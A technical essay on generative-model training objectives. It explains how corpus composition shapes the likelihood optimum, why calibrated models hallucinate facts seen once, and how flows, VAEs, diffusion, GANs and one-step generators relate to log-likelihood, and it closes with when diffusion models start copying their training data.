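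These examples refute the common argument that a model trained on human text must stop improving at the level of the humans who wrote it. Better predictions continue to raise the likelihood beyond that level. Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that the training task is harder than being an actual human, which he calls "naked mathematical truth".

Some readers of the essay objected to that comparison. One replied that being human has no fixed ceiling either, since more intelligent people do it better. Another exchange concerned the difference between the minimum of a loss and the loss a particular system can reach. Yudkowsky endorsed a milder reading, that the task is harder than performing it as well as a human does. The reader who proposed it added that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of π.

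That concession matters. A network trained to predict the digits of π from their position has a task of unlimited difficulty, and it may well remain hopeless at it. Nobody knows the true entropy of internet text, so nobody can read off from a model's loss how far it is from the optimum. Lists of factored numbers are also so rare that failing on all of them hardly changes the average. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the objective sets no ceiling at human ability, but it gives no estimate of how high training gets. (His title makes a further claim, about what kind of thing the trained model is, which the difficulty of the task does not settle.)

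### The corpus is part of the objective

In the cross-entropy formula, −Σ f(x) log q(x), the logarithm is the same for every model. Only f, the share of the training set that each item makes up, specifies what a model should learn. Adding, removing or repeating text changes f, and so changes the best possible model without changing the loss function.

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur equally often in an encyclopaedia and in a forum. In the encyclopaedia the next word is "Canberra" 98% of the time and "Sydney" 2% of the time. In the forum the figures are 60% and 40%. The table gives the optimal prediction for four training sets.

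| Training text | Best probability for "Canberra" | Best probability for "Sydney" | Lowest possible loss on this word, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources once | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Encyclopaedia four times, forum once | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Encyclopaedia only | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Forum only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

The encyclopaedia model is the most accurate about Australia, but its loss on the text in the first row is 1.21 bits, and the lowest possible loss there is 0.74. Further training on that text would therefore make "Sydney" more probable. A model that was certain of the right answer would have infinite loss on every row.

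The mixture matters this much only when the context doesn't reveal the source. If every forum page starts with a recognisable heading, the best model gives 60% after that heading and 98% after an encyclopaedia heading, whatever the proportions of the two sources in the mixture. A user could then get the better answer by writing a prompt that looks like an encyclopaedia entry.

GPT-2's training set resulted from such a choice. Radford and colleagues had found that a standard collection of web pages contained many unintelligible documents, so they built a new one from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They kept only links with a score of at least three from other users, which they treated as a sign that people found the page interesting, educational or funny. About eight million documents remained after they removed duplicates. A rough judgement of usefulness therefore entered the objective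 through f, even though the loss function had no term for it.

What counts as a likely next word depends closely on the training text. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and most of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. GPT-2 was trained on web text, where the next word is usually not the last in its sentence, so its predictions were slightly wrong for the test. When very common words were excluded from the answers, accuracy rose from 53% to 63%.

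### Facts that appear only once

The objective has no term for truth, and under some assumptions this has a provable consequence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. But if a model composes such sentences on its own, nearly all of them will be false, because the lunches they describe never happened. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

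The simplified setting favours the model. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each states at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The facts are also arbitrary, so nothing in the training set helps to decide whether a new statement is true. A regularity condition rules out unseen statements that are far more probable than the rest. The model must also be calibrated, meaning that statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in real text.

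Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training statements occur exactly once. Each of them would have been new to a training set made up of the other 9,999. This suggests that about 20% of the source's future statements will also be new, which is the Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for statements outside its training set. The training set doesn't show which of those are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

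With n training documents, the resulting bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term is negligible for lunches, but for birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, because each person has only 364 wrong dates. The bound is then useless unless nearly every fact appears only once.

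Kalai and colleagues later found a bound that avoids the large constant. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability is above one divided by the number of possible errors. They then imagine testing this classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

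Here δ measures miscalibration, and the ratio for birthdays is about 0.003. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Neither result makes hallucination inevitable, as Kalai and Vempala say. A model that always answers "I don't know" or recites random training documents makes no errors, but it predicts new text very poorly. A model that matched the data distribution exactly would also make no errors, if the source of the data made none. The falsehoods come from predicting as well as possible from limited data. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as the titles of most publications, or about facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. They expect later training to reduce hallucination but make models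 somewhat less calibrated.

Other researchers have questioned how much the bound implies for real models. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about the regularity of the probabilities, the error term grows with the size of the corpus, so the bound becomes uninformative when the corpus is large enough. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to turn the inequality into an equation with fixed coefficients, but found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Miscalibration also depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown outside artificial experiments. The theory therefore explains some errors convincingly but does not reliably predict how many a given chatbot will make.

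### Credit for the exact word

Iyer and colleagues raise a different objection. If a text has "mother" and the model gave "mom" the highest probability, the loss treats "mom" as an error. They argue that this biases models towards surface form and away from meaning. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) give the example of a model that assigns "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each when continuing a phrase about sun protection. The real text has "safety", so training lowers the score of "protection" just as it would for a wrong word with the same probability.

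That accurately describes one update, but training combines many. If writers use the two words equally often in such contexts, the updates cancel out once the model gives the words equal probability, as they did for the letters in the ten-letter example. Zheng and Shani's model, which had learned by next-token prediction in pre-training, gave the synonyms equal probability.

The objection still points to a real drawback. Choosing between two equally common synonyms adds one bit to the loss, however well the model predicts the meaning. Each passage also contains only one of the possible wordings, so the model has to learn from other passages that the synonyms are interchangeable.

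The proposed remedy is to reward concepts, meaning groups of interchangeable words. Iyer and colleagues average the log-probabilities of all the words in a group. This average is highest when the words are equally probable, even if writers strongly prefer one. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) instead takes the logarithm of the group's total probability, so how that probability is divided among the words has no effect. Zheng and Shani add a concept term to the ordinary loss, using a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts.

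Iyer and colleagues also tried keeping the loss the same and adding copies of the training sentences with one noun replaced, which changes only f. They report that concept training consistently beats ordinary training on seven benchmarks, but in their own results an ordinary baseline has the highest accuracy, 87%, on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their groups of synonyms are also loose enough that the new objective can reward a change of meaning, since the list for "cake" includes "pie" and "cookie".

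The evidence in *Conceptizer* is stronger. Zheng and Shani further trained nine models of up to eight billion parameters, with and without the concept term. The concept versions did better in 26 of 27 comparisons on science questions and 26 of 27 on classifying sentiment, with gains over ordinary training of at most two percentage points. The models given ordinary training still predicted text best overall. The smallest Llama model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 17.85 with ordinary training and 19.31 with the concept term, a difference of about 0.11 bits per token.

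Zheng and Shani also tried putting the extra weight only on the observed words, not on their synonyms. This did about as well on the downstream tasks, though it gave the synonyms less probability. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving nouns, verbs and adjectives more weight than other tokens, rather than from rewarding meaning.

### Narrow in form and narrow in content

The likelihood objective is narrow in form because it applies one formula to every text, scores only the probability the model gives to the wording that occurred, and weights each kind of text by its frequency in the corpus. How narrow it is in content depends on the corpus. The best model of a corpus of nursery rhymes needs to predict only nursery rhymes, while the best model of a large part of the web would need to predict programs, proofs, arguments and lies.

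Several of the critics' conclusions require the objective to be narrow in content, but their evidence is about its form. Franceschelli and Musolesi are right that nothing in the loss rewards novelty. It doesn't follow, as they go on to say, that a model's output will differ little from existing work "by design". A model that matched the data distribution exactly would produce texts as varied and surprising, on average, as the human texts it was trained on, though nothing in the loss would push it to exceed them. In a later paper, *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, they accept that systems built on language models already produce valuable, novel and surprising results. They still doubt that such systems can transform the rules of a field, partly because the systems sample from a model of human language.

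Poole's charge of plagiarism has a similar gap. He compares generation to finding a text with a similar context and taking its next word. But almost every context longer than a sentence or two is unique, so the word taken depends on how the model determines which contexts are similar, which the loss function doesn't specify.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a language model's function changes when developers train it further to give advice or answer questions. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. This may be right about chatbots, but a base model is still a next-token predictor. Their baseball and baking example is more useful here because it applies to base models too. Two models can share an objective in form and differ completely in what they can do, so saying that a model "only predicts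 the next token" is not enough to show that it is limited or harmless.

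## Which kinds of generator are trained on likelihood

A base language model computes the exact probability of each text in its training set. Many image generators cannot compute the exact probability of an image, so their designers train them on a different quantity. How close that quantity is to the log-likelihood varies widely between model families.

### Autoregressive models and flows

The chain rule applies to any data that form a sequence, so an autoregressive model can also generate an image one pixel value at a time. It takes the values so far and returns a distribution over the 256 possible levels of the next one. Its loss is the exact negative log-likelihood, just as for text. Generation is slow because a 32 by 32 colour image takes 3,072 predictions in a row.

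Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning*, describes generation more generally, as finding a function that turns random noise into something distributed like the data. A normalising flow is a network of this kind in which every step is reversible. During training the network runs backwards. It takes a real image x and computes the one noise vector z that would have produced it. If r is the density of the noise, then

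log q(x) = log r(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The determinant measures how much the map from x to z stretches a small region around x. Elamvazhuthi gives a one-dimensional example in which numbers start evenly spread between −1 and 1 and drift towards zero. Once each number has halved, they lie between −½ and ½, and their density has doubled from ½ to 1. The map back to the noise stretches everything by a factor of two, and the second term accounts for this factor.

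A textbook by Lu (2026) introduces flows by their exact likelihood and their reversibility. Flows must be reversible to compute the exact likelihood this way, which heavily restricts their design. The noise must have as many dimensions as the image. A general determinant for 3,072 dimensions also takes about 20 billion operations per image, so designers use only layers whose determinants are easy to compute. Glow, a flow of this type, assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training photographs.

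The term "exact" needs a qualification for images. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density could reach an infinite likelihood by placing infinitely tall spikes on them. Researchers therefore add a little random noise to each value before training. The model then maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the original whole-number image, as Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*.

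### Variational autoencoders

To generate an image, a variational autoencoder (VAE) first draws a short random code z. A network called the decoder, which does not need to be reversible, turns the code into a distribution over images, q(x | z). The probability of an image is the average of q(x | z) over all possible codes. Nobody can compute this average directly, because almost every code gives the image practically no probability and the few that give it more are hard to find.

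A second network, the encoder, learns to find them. It takes an image x and returns a distribution e(z | x) over codes that could have produced it. By Bayes' rule, every code z satisfies q(x) = r(z) q(x | z) / q(z | x), where q(z | x) is the true distribution of codes given the image. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log e(z | x), gives

log q(x) = log (r(z) q(x | z) / e(z | x)) + log (e(z | x) / q(z | x))

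The left side does not depend on z, so averaging over the encoder's codes leaves it unchanged:

log q(x) = E[log q(x | z)] − KL(e(z | x), r(z)) + KL(e(z | x), q(z | x))

The first two terms on the right are the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is another name for q(x)). A computer can estimate both. The first rewards accurate reconstruction of the image from its code, and the second penalises codes that would be unusual under r. The last term is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. It depends on the unknown q(z | x), but a KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed the log-likelihood.

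Suppose there are only two codes, each with probability 0.5, and the decoder assigns an image a probability of 0.8 given the first code and 0.2 given the second. The image's overall probability is 0.5, so its log-likelihood is −1 bit. Given the image, the true probabilities of the two codes are 0.8 and 0.2. The ELBO is also −1 bit if the encoder returns these probabilities, but it is −1.32 bits if the encoder returns 0.5 for each code.

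Training a variational autoencoder (VAE) can raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO) either by making the data more probable or by improving the encoder without changing that probability. Training may even produce a model that assigns the data slightly lower probability but whose codes are easier for the encoder to find. In this sense VAEs approximate maximum likelihood, and nobody can tell from the loss how far the ELBO is below the log-likelihood.

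### Energy-based models and score matching

An energy-based model assigns each image an energy E(x) and sets its probability to q(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z. The normaliser Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible image, which no computer can carry out. Maximum likelihood is still the goal in principle. Following its gradient lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model, but drawing those images requires a long random simulation at every training step. Contrastive divergence starts the simulation at a training image and runs it for only a few steps, which gives a rough and biased estimate of the likelihood gradient.

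Score matching avoids the normaliser, Z, by training the model to match the score of the data. The score is the slope of the log-density. It gives the direction in which a small change to an image would make it more probable, and how quickly. Z is the same for every image, so it vanishes when we take the slope. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's score and that of the data.

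Matching the score, which is the slope of the log density, differs from maximising likelihood. Suppose the data split equally between two bell-curve clusters at −3 and +3, and a model gets the shape and position of both curves right but puts 90% of its probability on the one at +3. Its forward KL is 0.74 bits, yet its score is almost perfect on the data, because the slope within either cluster hardly depends on how much probability the other one has. The score is noticeably wrong only between the clusters, where there are no data to reveal the error.

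Adding enough noise to the data fixes this, because the clusters merge and the slope of the merged curve does depend on the proportions. Diffusion models use this by matching scores at many noise levels at once.

### Diffusion models

Training a diffusion model starts by mixing a training image x with random noise ε:

z = αx + σε

The network receives z and the noise level, and returns a guess ε̂ at the noise. Its loss is the squared error of this guess. The guess also gives the score, which is −ε̂/σ, so denoising and score matching are the same task. (On a finite training set, the exact minimiser of this loss would regenerate the training images.)

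Training has to cover every noise level, and it can count some more heavily than others. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, write all the common diffusion losses in one form:

loss = ½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ

Here λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, log(α²/σ²). It is large for a nearly clean image and very negative for nearly pure noise. The losses differ only in the weighting w(λ).

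If the weight w is the same at every noise level, the loss is the negative ELBO up to a constant. A diffusion model is in effect a VAE with a fixed encoder that only adds noise, so training adjusts only the denoising half. Song and colleagues reached the same weighting from score matching. They showed that the forward KL from data to model is at most the weighted sum of score errors, plus a small term for the difference between fully noised data and pure noise. The bound is exact if the network's output is the true score of some diffusion process that ends in pure noise, a condition that real networks meet only roughly.

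Training on the bound can produce a model that assigns about as much likelihood to the data as models trained on the exact likelihood. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues reached 2.83 bits per dimension, where lower is better. They list 2.80 for the best autoregressive model of the time, 2.87 for a very deep VAE and 2.98 for the best earlier flow.

One trained network also defines two different generators. The first removes noise with some fresh randomness at each step, and the bound applies to it. The second follows a smooth path from noise to image without further randomness, which makes it a continuous version of a normalising flow. A computer can evaluate its likelihood by following the path from the image (t = 0) back to the noise (t = 1) and adding up how much the velocity field v spreads nearby points apart:

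log q(x) = log r(z) + ∫ div v(xₜ, t) dt

Training on this formula directly would require solving the whole path at every update, so people train on denoising instead. Song and colleagues stress that a better bound for the random generator does not guarantee a better likelihood for the smooth one, though the two improved together in their experiments.

### What leaving the likelihood weighting buys

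Most image generators do not use the likelihood weighting. The popular noise-prediction loss draws noise levels at random from a schedule and averages the unweighted squared errors. Kingma and Gao calculate that, with the usual "cosine" schedule, this amounts to w(λ) = sech(λ/2). An error at λ = 10, where the signal has about 22,000 times the power of the noise, counts 1/74 as much as an error at λ = 0, where signal and noise have equal power.

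Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, mixes image and noise as (1 − t)x + tε and trains the network to predict the velocity ε − x. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the likelihood weighting for this loss as (1 − t)/t, which makes an error at t = 0.01 count 99 times as much as one at t = 0.5. The paper adds that a constant weighting, which counts the two errors equally, also performs decently.

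Song and colleagues trained the same network with both kinds of weighting, so their figures isolate the effect of the loss. Lower is better in every column:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10: bits per dimension | CIFAR-10: FID | ImageNet, 32 × 32: bits per dimension | ImageNet, 32 × 32: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weighting | 3.16 | 3.98 | 3.90 | 8.34 |
| Likelihood weighting | 3.06 | 5.18 | 3.91 | 17.75 |
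| Likelihood weighting, noise levels drawn more cleverly | 2.95 | 6.03 | 3.86 | 11.15 |

The last row shows a gain of about 650 bits per image on CIFAR-10, but FID worsens by half. On ImageNet the gain is only about 120 bits, and FID worsens by a third. Song and colleagues call the loss of quality slight and saw no obvious difference between the pictures.

The middle row shows a separate problem. Each training step uses only a random sample of noise levels, and the likelihood weighting makes the loss depend heavily on which levels are drawn. On ImageNet the loss varied so much that training on the likelihood bound slightly worsened the likelihood. Drawing the heavily weighted levels more often, and correcting for the uneven sampling, cut the variance of the loss on CIFAR-10 from 98 to 0.07.

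The usual explanation for the better pictures is that the likelihood weighting devotes too much of the training to barely visible pixel detail. In support of this, Esfandiari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reducing the training images to five bits per value (32 brightness levels instead of 256) can improve how the generated pictures look. *Loss Functions in Diffusion Models* (Kumar et al., 2025) also reports better FID scores on CIFAR-10 with a weighted loss than with the likelihood bound, both for networks that predict noise and for those that predict velocity.

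Weights are also chosen for convenience in training. *Variance-Aware Adaptive Weighting for Diffusion Model Training* (2026) sets them without reference to likelihood, so that the loss varies by similar amounts at every noise level, and reports a better FID than the alternatives it tested.

### Likelihood of noisier data

Kingma and Gao showed that many of these weightings are closer to maximum likelihood than they look. Suppose w is 1 for light noise and 3 for heavy noise. The loss is then the ordinary bound for clean images plus twice the part of that bound that covers heavy noise. That part is itself a likelihood bound for images noised to the level where heavy noise begins. The loss can be split in this way for any w that never falls as the noise increases, so training with such a weighting maximises an ELBO on a mixture of noised copies of the data.

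Flow matching satisfies the condition, but the cosine noise-prediction loss and the loss of EDM, the quality-trained model that Esfandiari and colleagues used, do not. Kingma and Gao found that changing these losses to satisfy the condition did not reduce quality. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, replacing the cosine loss's weighting with a rising one improved FID from 1.85 to 1.68. A rising version of EDM's weighting gave an FID of 1.43, compared with 1.45 for their reproduction of the original.

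With such a loss, training mostly fits the distribution of blurred and speckled images, because the clean images typically get only a very small share of the total weight. Dividing by that share would give a bound on the clean images' likelihood, but the bound would be far too loose to be useful. I would therefore not conclude that image generators maximise likelihood.

Many systems also run the diffusion on compressed data. Stable Diffusion, for example, first compresses each picture with a separately trained encoder. Even with a perfect likelihood weighting, the loss would then relate to the likelihood of the compressed codes, not of the pixels.

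### Diffusion models for text

Text has no noise in the ordinary sense, so the most common kind of diffusion language model hides tokens. During training, it draws a number t between 0 and 1, replaces each token by a blank "mask" with probability t, and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Its loss is a weighted cross-entropy, which bounds the exact one:

−log q(x) ≤ E[(1/t) × sum over hidden tokens of −log q(token | visible tokens)]

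The factor 1/t makes the loss an average over every order in which the tokens could be predicted. For a text of two tokens, averaging over t gives equal weight to the cases where both tokens are hidden and the cases where only one is. The total is then the average of two ordinary losses, one for predicting the text from left to right and the other for predicting it from right to left.

Suppose the model gives "New York" a probability of 0.0003 when it starts with "New" and 0.0004 when it starts with "York". If it picks the order at random, it produces the phrase with probability 0.00035, or 11.48 bits. The loss instead averages the code lengths for the two orders, 11.70 and 11.29 bits, which gives 11.50. The two results differ only because the two orders give the phrase different probabilities.

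*Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023) proved a similar bound for a network that learns how much more probable one text is than another. Researchers can use the bound to report a perplexity for such models, but this figure is an upper limit, so comparing it with the exact perplexity of an autoregressive model slightly disadvantages the diffusion model.

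The same loss works for images if each pixel value serves as a token, and here too people get better pictures by changing the weights. Shi and Titsias (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives*, trained a masked model of 204 million parameters on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels with six weightings:

| Weighting | Rises with the noise? | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | Constant | 6.84 |
| Cosine noise-prediction | No | 11.14 |
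| EDM | Almost | 4.42 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 3.91 |
| Flow matching | Yes | 3.43 |
| Simple (plain cross-entropy on hidden pixels) | Yes | 2.96 |

A larger model with the simple weighting reached 1.92. The experiments measured only image quality, so the table doesn't show how much each weighting lowered the likelihood.

Shi and Titsias reject the usual explanation about visible detail, or at least think it incomplete. They prove that a rising weighting combines several bounds, each on average at least as tight as the standard ELBO. However, these bounds belong to a modified generator, in which an ideal decoder takes over the last part of the denoising. They acknowledge that nobody can run this decoder, because it would need the true data distribution. The actual generator uses the trained network to the end. Their theorem justifies rising weightings as bounds and agrees with the ranking in the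 table, but it doesn't show that they raise the likelihood of the model that people use.

### Adversarial networks

Adversarial training, the remedy that Huszár proposed, is the method behind generative adversarial networks (GANs). The network that learns to tell real images from generated ones is called the discriminator. It returns D(x), its estimated probability that an image x is real, and both it and the generator train on the same quantity:

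V = E over real images [log D(x)] + E over generated images [log(1 − D(x))]

The discriminator's parameters move to raise V and the generator's move to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the data distribution. Substituting this, with base-2 logarithms, gives

V = 2 × JS(p, q) − 2

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is the average of two KL divergences, one from the data and one from the model, each measured against an equal mixture of the two distributions.

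Like the forward KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimises, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the model matches the data, but it penalises errors differently. For the model that reproduces only half of the data, the forward KL is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.31 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. Adversarial training can therefore result in a generator that leaves out whole kinds of image.

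Even this description is idealised. In practice the discriminator is never perfect, the two networks take turns making small updates, and designers often give the generator a modified loss because the original provides too weak a signal early in training.

No likelihood appears anywhere in this procedure, and usually none is available afterwards. The generator is not reversible, so the formula for flows doesn't apply. It typically starts from far fewer random numbers than there are pixel values, so its possible outputs form a thin sheet in the space of all images. A new photograph will almost certainly lie off the sheet, where the model's density is zero and the log-likelihood is minus infinity. (A VAE also starts from a short code, but its decoder returns a distribution that spreads over the whole space.)

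Generative models now often combine an adversarial loss with other losses. Esfandiari and colleagues list an FID of 1.87 and 2.43 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for one example, Consistency Trajectory Models, which generate an image in two steps. Both figures are better than those for the combination of two diffusion models, though the comparison isn't strict, because the training used altered copies of the images and a different correction for whole-number pixels. Adding an adversarial loss evidently doesn't have to make a model's likelihood much worse.

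### Generators that need only one step

Diffusion models are slow to generate images because they run the network many times, about 550 in Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Much recent research is on losses that let a model produce a good image in a single run, and these losses are further from likelihood than diffusion losses are.

*Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) changes what the network predicts. Flow matching learns the velocity v at each instant on the path between image and noise. MeanFlow learns the average velocity u between two times r and t, so one subtraction, x = z − u, covers the whole distance from noise to image. The training data don't reveal this average directly, but the two velocities satisfy an identity:

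u = v − (t − r) × du/dt

Training computes the right-hand side of the identity, partly from the network's own current output, and moves the network's prediction towards it. When r equals t, the identity reduces to u = v, which is ordinary flow matching. Over longer intervals, the loss measures whether the network's predictions are consistent with each other and doesn't evaluate the probability of a training image under the one-step generator. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) uses the method to generate short sequences of actions for a control system.

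Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, abandon the path altogether. Each generated image, represented by a list of features, gets a direction in which it should move. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) writes this drift as

V(x) = E[k(x, b⁺)(b⁺ − x)] − E[k(x, b⁻)(b⁻ − x)]

where b⁺ is a real example, b⁻ is another generated one, and k is larger for more similar pairs. Real examples attract the generated image and generated ones repel it. If a real example lies to its right and a generated one equally far to its left, both terms push it to the right. Training treats x + V(x) as a fixed target and adjusts the generator to come closer to it. Once the generated distribution matches the data, attraction and repulsion cancel and the drift is zero.

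Deng and colleagues trained one-step generators with a loss that contains no log-probability. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, they report an FID of 1.54 when generating compressed codes and 1.61 when generating pixels directly, the best one-step results at the time.

Drifting may not lower a fixed measure of mismatch. Following the gradient of a quantity always changes that quantity in one direction, but *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (2026) claims that drifting fields are not gradients of any quantity. The paper also tests an objective based on the logarithm of estimated densities. A model trained on this objective reached an FID of 9.35 on ImageNet after 30,000 training steps. We can't yet tell which approach is better, because that model was smaller than the one Deng and colleagues used and was trained for less than a sixth as many steps.

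### The families side by side

Autoregressive models and flows are trained to maximise the exact likelihood, VAEs and masked language models are trained to maximise an approximation to it, and adversarial networks are trained on a different objective. Image diffusion models are harder to classify, because their loss would bound the likelihood with one weighting, but most practitioners use another.

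| Family | Loss | Relation to log-likelihood | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive models | Cross-entropy of each next element | Exact | Most language models; some image and audio generators |
| Normalising flows | Log-density of the noise plus log-determinant | Exact for continuous data, a bound for whole-number pixels | Estimating densities, especially in science |
| Variational autoencoders | Reconstruction error plus KL divergence of the codes | Lower bound, with a gap that depends on the encoder | Compressing images for diffusion models |
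| Energy-based models | Contrastive divergence or score matching | Biased estimate of the gradient, or a different measure of mismatch | Mostly research |
| Diffusion, likelihood weighting | Squared denoising error | Bound | Estimating densities and compression |
| Diffusion and flow matching, usual weightings | Squared error in noise or velocity | Reweighted bound, often equivalent to a bound on noised data | Most image and video generators |
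| Masked diffusion language models | Weighted cross-entropy on hidden tokens | Bound | A minority of language models |
| Adversarial networks | Two-player classification loss | None | Fast image generation; an extra term in other losses |
| MeanFlow and drifting models | Squared distance to a target built partly from the model's own output | No direct relation | Research on one-step generation |

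## Why a perfect fit would copy the training data, and why trained models do not

Whatever the loss, training computes it on a finite set of examples. The model with the highest possible likelihood on that set would put all its probability on those examples, so it could only reproduce them and would not be useful.

### The best possible score on a finite set

That model is the empirical distribution f, which was a sensible choice for the ten letters. But when the training data is a collection of photographs with no two alike, a model with unrestricted capacity that maximises the likelihood can only return those photographs, picked at random. Researchers call this memorisation, and also use the word for near-copies.

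CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a model that copied them would have a loss of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits per image. The diffusion model that Song and colleagues trained for likelihood has a loss of about 8,700 bits per image. But the copying model's loss would be infinite on any image outside the training set.

The same thing happens with text. Suppose the whole corpus is "The cat sat" and "The dog ran". The best model starts with "The", follows it with "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, and then always finishes the sentence as it appears in the corpus, so it gives "The cat ran" a probability of zero. In a real corpus, almost every opening longer than a sentence or two occurs only once, and after such an opening the best model gives a probability of one to the token that came next. After an opening that never occurs in the corpus, such as "A bird", the training loss is the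 same whatever the model predicts. Minimising the training loss therefore doesn't determine how a model responds to a new prompt.

### The ideal denoiser

A diffusion model trains on denoising error instead of these probabilities, but a perfect fit has the same result. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ has turned one of the training points y₁, …, yₙ into x. Guessing the noise is equivalent to guessing the clean point. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the points that x could have come from, each weighted by its probability given x. Bayes' rule supplies the weights, as Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) explain in *Beyond Sample Copying*:

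D(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Under heavy noise the weights are nearly equal, so the guess is close to the average of the whole training set. Under light noise the nearest training point has almost all the weight.

With only two training points, at −1 and +1, the ratio of the weights is exp(2x/σ²) and the formula reduces to

D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

Now suppose that the two points were really a sample from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess for that source would be x/(1 + σ²). For a noisy point at x = 0.2, the two denoisers give these guesses:

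| Noise level σ | Ideal for the two training points | Ideal for the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.9999 | 0.19 |

Generation moves a point towards the denoiser's current guess while the noise level falls. With the two-point denoiser, a point at 0.2 ends up at +1 and a point at −0.2 ends up at −1. With the bell-curve denoiser, either point stays close to where it started, which is a good new sample.

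The two-point denoiser nevertheless has the lower training loss. At σ = 0.2, its average squared error on the two training points is almost zero, compared with 0.04 for the bell-curve denoiser. On new points from the bell curve, its error rises to about 0.40, while the bell-curve denoiser's error is still 0.04.

A small error in the denoiser can prevent the copying. Kaiser and Kollmann imitate an imperfect network by treating the position of each training point as uncertain. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5, the denoiser's guess at x = 0.2 and σ = 0.2 drops from 0.9999 to 0.25. With training points spaced around a circle, they found that the exact denoiser led to the training points, whereas the imperfect one approached the circle more smoothly and produced new positions.

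### Training usually stops before copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured when a real network begins to copy its training images (*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025). They trained a four-million-parameter network on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

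Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the training set. The model began copying training images only after roughly 300 updates per image, or about 300,000 updates for 1,024 faces and nearly ten million for 32,768. In between, it generated good new faces, and this period lengthened as the training set grew.

With 512 images in each update, 300 updates per training image amount to about 150,000 passes over the data. Larger training sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size when every update used the entire set, so that one update was one pass. The number of passes therefore can't be the whole explanation.

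Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal denoiser for the training set. At low noise, its output changes abruptly between the neighbourhoods of different training images, as tanh(x/σ²) does around zero. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation to this denoiser is close to the ideal denoiser for the distribution the images came from.

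Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in far larger networks. Their CIFAR-10 models had about half a billion parameters, or ten for every pixel value in the largest training set, which had 16,384 images. Limited capacity to store the training images therefore can't explain why the models produced new ones. After 262,144 updates, about 1% of the images from the model trained on the largest set were copies, and the share reached 100% for smaller sets. When they stopped training on the largest set as the training and validation losses separated, the model produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4.

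They also trained a masked diffusion model of 165 million parameters on at most 262,144 characters of Wikipedia text. It also began to copy the text after a training time proportional to the amount of text. They explain this with a simplified theory of network training, in which the time to learn the sharp pull towards each training point grows in proportion to the number of points.

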